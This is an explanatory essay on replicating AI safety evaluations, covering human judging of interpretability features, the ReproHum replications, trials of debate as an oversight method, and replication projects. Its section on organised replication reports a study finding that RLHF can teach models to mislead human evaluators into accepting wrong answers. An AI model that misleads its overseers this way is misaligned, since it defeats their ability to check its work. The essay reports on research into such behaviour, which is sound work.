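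A few examples can prove that a method sometimes works. If a feature reliably responds to text about kidney stones, the method has found at least one meaningful feature. But a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features. If only 1% of a million made sense, a researcher would still have 10,000 to choose examples from. To support a claim about the method as a whole, researchers need to draw features at random, for the same reason they need to sample items at random in a rating study.

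Whether raters agree with a description also depends on which texts or images they see. Suppose a feature's 20 strongest responses are all to pictures of dogs. Raters who see only those pictures will agree with the description "dogs", even if the feature also responds weakly to cats and ignores most other dogs.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) designed a fairer test in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. They drew 100 neurons, the basic units of a neural network, at random from each of two image-recognition models. Crowdworkers marked which images contained the concept in each description of a neuron. The images included some that activated the neuron only weakly. The researchers then compared the marks with how strongly the neuron had responded to each image. For the best of five methods of generating descriptions, the average correlation between the two was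 only about 0.2.

Careless marking probably lowered that figure somewhat. In a pilot, the crowdworkers were wrong about 13% of the time. When a concept is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct marks, as they can with rare harms. The researchers reduced the problem by showing more of the images likely to contain the concept and combining the crowdworkers' answers with a computer model's estimates. They also warn that crowdworkers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

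Very few recent studies have people judge explanations of features inside language models. One exception is *C²R* (2026), in which three people used descriptions of 30 features from Gemma-2-2B to predict when each feature would activate. This was to check whether GPT-5-mini could do the judging instead. Its answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.74. But three people and 30 features are too few to show that it can replace human judges for other models or more difficult features.

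Interpretability studies often involve no people. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a good way to select features, taking 100 at random and the 100 that did the most damage when removed. Two language models then described the features and tested each other's descriptions. The results show whether another model can use a description, but an engineer might find the same description vague or misleading.

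### Checking an explanation by changing the model

Some interpretability claims can be tested without human judges. If researchers think a feature makes a model refuse requests, they can strengthen it and see whether refusals increase, then switch it off and see whether they decrease. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this idea in "intervention scoring", which rates how interpretable the effects of changing a feature are. Interventions are better evidence of what a feature does than people's judgments that its description is convincing.

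The test can still be circular. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) criticise an earlier study of search models that used the same relevant documents to choose which features to strengthen and to measure the improvement. The result showed that the model's features contained the information needed to find those documents, but not that anyone could have picked the right features without already knowing which documents were relevant. Testing the chosen features on new searches would have been more convincing.

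An intervention can also show that a feature has an effect without showing that its description is correct. If strengthening a feature makes a model write about London, the feature might represent London, British cities or travel. Researchers would need to try texts that distinguish these possibilities, and someone would have to judge the results. Oikarinen and colleagues note that their test covers only what activates a neuron, and that descriptions of its effects on the output need a different method.

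Even a correct explanation may not help the person who reads it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the best heatmaps were correct by design, which is more certainty than an intervention on a real model can provide, but 28 of the 51 people who saw them scored below 80%. According to *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, a position paper based on recent conference papers and a survey of practitioners, explanations rarely affect what people do in practice. Developers can rely on interventions to show that a feature causes refusals, but to show that an explanation helps auditors oversee a model, they have to test it on auditors.

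## What happens when human evaluations are repeated

An explanation tool that helps one group of auditors may not help another, and researchers can only find out by repeating the study, which they have rarely done in AI safety. The closest equivalent is ReproHum, a British-funded project in which laboratories in several countries repeated human evaluations of language systems, such as programs that summarise documents or simplify medical text. Its researchers call these studies "reproductions", but they are replications because the laboratories recruited new raters.

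### Finding studies to repeat

Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, describe how hard it was to find studies suitable for repeating. They searched two leading publications for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned both "human evaluation" and "participants" and found 177. They excluded 61, including papers that ran no evaluation of their own, studies that needed specialists such as doctors, and studies that would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments to raters.

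Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 papers gave enough public information for someone else to repeat the study, so the team emailed the authors. Seventy-one never replied. Of the 45 who did, only 20 could supply enough detail to continue, and further rounds of questions produced a full description for 15 papers. Information was most often missing because the author had left a position, usually as a graduate student, and had not kept the files.

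The team chose six experiments and found flaws or errors in five, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024), which grew out of the same work, recommends preregistration, more piloting and better testing of code. These measures help only future studies. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a large analysis of how researchers report human evaluations, finds that adopting reporting frameworks has not fully solved the underlying problems.

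ReproHum's exclusions limit what its results imply for AI safety. It would have rejected the study in which psychiatrists rated chatbot replies because it needed specialists, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues because it cost too much. Its findings come from fairly cheap studies that used ordinary raters and whose authors were willing to help.

### How often the results came back

ReproHum's main measure of success is a version of the coefficient of variation, which expresses the spread of scores as a percentage of their average. Once the scale is shifted to start at zero, the measure for one original score and one replication score is almost exactly the difference between them divided by their average.

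Raters in one study scored the readability of computer-generated questions about children's stories from 1 to 5. The best system averaged 4.71 in the original study and 3.85 in a replication. On a scale starting at zero, these scores are 3.71 and 2.85, which differ by 0.86, or 26% of their average. The project rates differences of up to about 10% as good, up to about 30% as medium, and larger ones as poor.

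This measure can make small differences look large when scores are close to zero. In another study, one system's count of repetitions rose from 0 to 13 across 100 texts, which gave a variation of 199%, about the highest possible value. ReproHum therefore also reports how many pairs of systems stayed in the same order. In the readability replication, all three pairs did so despite the lower scores, which may be all a developer choosing between systems needs to know.

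*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) brings together the results of three annual rounds of replications, of which 2025 was probably the last. The results cover 26 measurements, such as the fluency of one set of texts. By the project's cutoffs, agreement between the original and the replications was good for eight measurements, medium for 13 and poor for five.

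The order of systems held up somewhat better. *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) reports results from the project's partner laboratories. Across these and the 2025 results, 11 of 22 replications kept every pair of systems in the original order. In total, 116 of 154 pairs (75%) stayed in order, where random scores would have kept about half. The similarity between the 11 out of 22 and psychology's replication rate means little, because the projects define success differently and the order of two systems is easier to reproduce than the order of seven.

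Measurements with more raters tended to replicate better. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 had a variation below 23%. But many of these studies also asked simple questions, so the number of raters may not be the reason. Side-by-side comparisons had an average variation of 16%, compared with 23% for direct ratings. With only about ten measurements of each kind, this difference could easily be due to chance.

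One of the worst results was for factual accuracy, which matters more for safety than fluency does. Two people had checked scientific definitions written by three systems, and agreed that 16%, 33% and 67% of each system's definitions, respectively, contained errors. When two new people checked them, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the systems disappeared. Belz and colleagues then gave language models the same task. The models' answers resembled those of the original checkers, and the researchers took this as a sign that the original results were closer to the truth. A specialist's check would have been better evidence, since language models can share people's misconceptions.

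### One study repeated twice

In 2020, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues tested two AI systems that explain why a news claim is true or false. One learned to write explanations and judge claims at the same time, and the other learned to write explanations separately. Three raters ranked both systems' explanations and a human-written one by coverage, that is, whether they included all the important points.

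Two teams repeated this part of the study. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) gave the original instructions to three doctoral students with experience of fact-checking and similar tasks, who ranked explanations of 40 claims. A team at Peking University also used three raters. The table shows the average ranks that Belz and Thomson calculated, where 1 is best.

| Explanation | Original | Loakman and Lin | Peking University |
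|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 1.48 | 1.62 | 2.18 |
| AI, learned together | 1.68 | 1.78 | 1.62 |
| AI, learned separately | 1.89 | 2.05 | 1.93 |

Loakman and Lin report slightly different averages in their own paper, but in the same order. Their replication kept the order within all three pairs, while the other replication kept it in only one because the human-written explanations fell from first place to last.

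Both replications supported the original paper's main claim, that the system that learned both tasks together gave better explanations than the other. The human-written explanations were there for comparison. A reader who saw only the counts would miss this and conclude that the second replication had mostly failed.

With three raters, one person can change the result. Two of Loakman and Lin's raters preferred the human-written explanations to the better system's, by 0.65 and 0.20 of a rank, while the third preferred the system's by 0.13. If all three had rated like the third, the system's explanations would have ranked above the human-written ones. The reversal at Peking University was larger, at 0.56, so its raters may also have understood "coverage" differently. Both teams reused claims from the original study, so neither could show whether the result holds for other claims.

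A second replication can also show that the original result was the unusual one. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser tried to repeat an evaluation of DExperts, a method for steering language models away from toxic text. The original raters judged two texts equally fluent in 33% to 40% of comparisons, but the new raters did so in 19% to 23%. Dinkar and colleagues could not have known from these two results which group of raters was unusual. Another laboratory's results then correlated at 0.75 with those of the first replication and at 0.07 with the original.

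Repeating human ratings can even change an AI system that learns from them. Another team in the 2024 round had new people label the sentiment of comments that mixed Malayalam and English. The number of comments labelled "mixed feelings" rose from 70 to 144. When the team retrained two classifiers on the new labels, the simpler one's scores differed from its old scores by an average of about 48% and the stronger one's by about 24%, though the stronger one still scored higher. Nobody seems to have run the same test on a chatbot's preference labels, though a developer would want to know whether new raters would produce a model that behaves differently.

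### Direct and conceptual replication

ReproHum's studies are direct replications, which copy the original method as closely as possible. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different method, such as new tasks or another measure of success. FORRT's *Replication and meta-research*, a guide for teachers, defines replication as repeating research with "identical or similar methods", which allows for both.

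If a direct replication fails, the original finding becomes less credible, unless the different result comes from some detail that nobody thought important. If a conceptual replication fails, the original finding may still hold under its own conditions. A successful conceptual replication is more impressive than a successful direct one, because the finding has survived a change of method. But researchers can explain away failed conceptual replications by pointing to the changes in method, and publish only the successes.

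In its first round, ReproHum tried to match every detail of the original studies, which proved impossible. In later rounds, when a detail was missing, the organisers agreed on a sensible substitute and had both laboratories use it. They reasoned that a good evaluation should give similar results despite small changes.

### Whether debate helps people find the right answer

The best-known series of conceptual replications in AI safety concerns debate, the method that Irving and Askell wanted to test on people. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two trials in 2022, followed by Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024. All the trials used hard multiple-choice questions about long stories. Debaters who knew the story argued for a right and a wrong answer, and judges who had not read it in full chose between them.

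| Trial | Who debated | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, one round | People | No improvement | No arguments |
| Parrish, two rounds | People | No improvement | No arguments |
| Michael | People | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Khan | AI models | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |

The results changed between 2022 and 2023, but the researchers were asking different questions. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested whether debate was better than no arguments at all. In 2023, Michael and colleagues tested whether it was better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and is wrong half the time. If such an adviser often misleads people, debate could be better than consultancy but no better than giving people no arguments. Better AI cannot explain the change in results, because people wrote the arguments in both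 years.

The debates had also improved. In 2022, judges read arguments that people had written in advance. In 2023, they could question the debaters, some of whom had experience in competitive debate, and the debaters could reveal exact quotations from the story.

Khan and colleagues let their AI debaters quote the story and marked which quotations were genuine. These quotations may matter as much as the arguments. In the first of the 2022 trials, showing judges short extracts from the story improved their accuracy, but arguments did not. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges with no help saw none of the text, so some of the rise from 60% to 88% probably came from reading parts of the story. Testing a group that saw only the quotations would show how much.

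Chance could explain some of the difference between 84% and 74%. Detecting a gap that size with 80% power takes about 256 independent judgements per condition, and one judge's verdicts across several debates are not independent. But Khan and colleagues found that debate had the same ten-point advantage over a single adviser with different judges and with AI debaters, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

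Models may have mattered more for the later results. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4, debate had no clear advantage over a single adviser. Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and choosing the strongest, and judges' accuracy rose with the debaters' persuasiveness.

Taken together, two trials from 2025 are less encouraging. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that AI debate raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points compared with a single AI adviser. But Gabriel Recchia and colleagues told participants that an AI was usually right, and found that simple methods of helping people check its answers had no overall advantage. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the AI was wrong, but not overall.

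The difference probably depends on how reliable the adviser is. Someone who always believed the adviser would score 50% if it were right half the time and 90% if it were right 90% of the time. The second score is higher than the judges achieved with debate in 2024. Debate is therefore most useful when people cannot safely trust the AI. Safety researchers worry about that situation, but these trials do not show how often it arises.

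The change from null to positive results seems to come mostly from how the experiments were designed, especially what they compared debate with. There is fairly good evidence that debate is better than an unreliable adviser, since that result has held with different debaters, judges and topics, but much weaker evidence that it is better than just showing people the relevant text. To test this, researchers could use the same questions throughout and randomly assign the judges to quotations alone, a single adviser or a debate. They could also vary how often the adviser is right.

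### When the original model is gone

A direct replication of an AI debate needs the same models as debaters, but companies withdraw commercial models. Even a model that is still available may give different answers when rerun. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) reran several software studies that had used commercial models. Most results appeared to hold in some of the studies but not in others.

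New judges can still read the old transcripts, though this works less well if the original judges could question the debaters. Researchers can learn more if the same new judges assess both the old transcripts and new debates between current models. If the original judges reached 88% accuracy, and new judges reach 87% on the old transcripts but 75% on the new debates, the drop probably comes from the models. If the new judges reach 75% on both, the original judges were probably unusual, or something about recruitment or the set-up has changed.

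This only works if the original researchers kept the right material. The replications so far suggest what to archive:

| What to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Every output that raters saw, in the order shown | Sixteen authors who replied to Belz and colleagues could not send the outputs or the interface |
| Full instructions, training and practice items | Raters may apply a word such as "coverage" differently |
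| How raters were recruited and paid | The number of participants was unclear in 59 of 116 papers |
| A working copy of the interface | Software it depends on may disappear |
| Each rating, with an anonymous rater ID | Dinkar and colleagues had no individual responses to compare with their own |
| The code that calculated the results | Others can find and correct errors |

In *With a Little Help from the Authors*, Plátek, Lango and Dušek (2023) repeated a study of a tool that finds mistakes in translations. The original researchers had published their code and careful documentation, but their rating interface no longer ran because some of the software it needed had disappeared. The replication was possible only because they had also saved a complete working copy. Plátek and colleagues then found a bug in the scoring code that had dropped some of the ratings. Because they had the original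 ratings, they could correct both sets of results, and they found that the bug had made little difference.

The people made a much bigger difference. In the original study, 36% of the passages the tool flagged as omissions were real omissions, compared with 14% in the replication. The tool still seemed better at finding omissions than additions, but the lower figure would matter to a translator deciding whether to use it.

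### Organised replication in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want to make replication routine. Zephaniah Roe, posting online as zroe1, reported difficulty replicating several well-received safety papers and suggested that about $200,000 a year could pay for a small team to check most of the important ones. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a proposal for such a team, lists five criteria for choosing papers:

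- how much the paper influences public discussion, policy or the practices of AI companies
- how much other research depends on it
- how likely it seems to fail
- how much time and money a replication would take
- how recent it is

These criteria make sense for deciding what to check first, but if the team chooses papers that seem likely to fail, the failure rate it finds will not represent the field as a whole. The proposal warns of a related problem, that people who go looking for bad papers will find them, and suggests letting the community vote on some of the choices. A random sample of influential papers would give a fairer estimate of the field's failure rate.

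Commenters on the proposal objected that AI companies may already test important findings before using them, and that papers that become important enough attract criticism anyway. The proposer doubted that companies do much of this testing, and pointed out that other researchers don't benefit if the results stay private. By the time a paper is famous, others may also have built on a mistake in it.

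In summer 2026, Second Look Research ran a fellowship for replicating AI safety papers. It now plans to rerun some experiments whenever a major new model appears, at up to about $5,000 per paper. Its examples, which include tests of whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers, are all experiments on models and involve no human participants.

A 2025 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback could make models better at convincing people that wrong answers were right. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined one of its experiments, in which a model answered questions about stories. Rerunning the original code gave a similar result. The model earned more reward in training, but its accuracy fell slightly. However, the code had cut the stories so short that the model could not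 have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. With the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

They then cut the stories again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was a major reason the original model failed to learn. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown whether the corrected model would have misled anyone.

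No organised AI safety effort appears to have repeated a study with human participants yet. Such studies take longer to arrange than rerunning code because they need ethical approval and suitable participants. They are not always expensive, however, and Loakman and Lin paid their three raters only £15 each. Many preference-labelling and red-teaming studies have stored replies that new raters could judge. Paying a few dozen people to do this would often cost less than some of the model experiments that Second Look Research plans to rerun.
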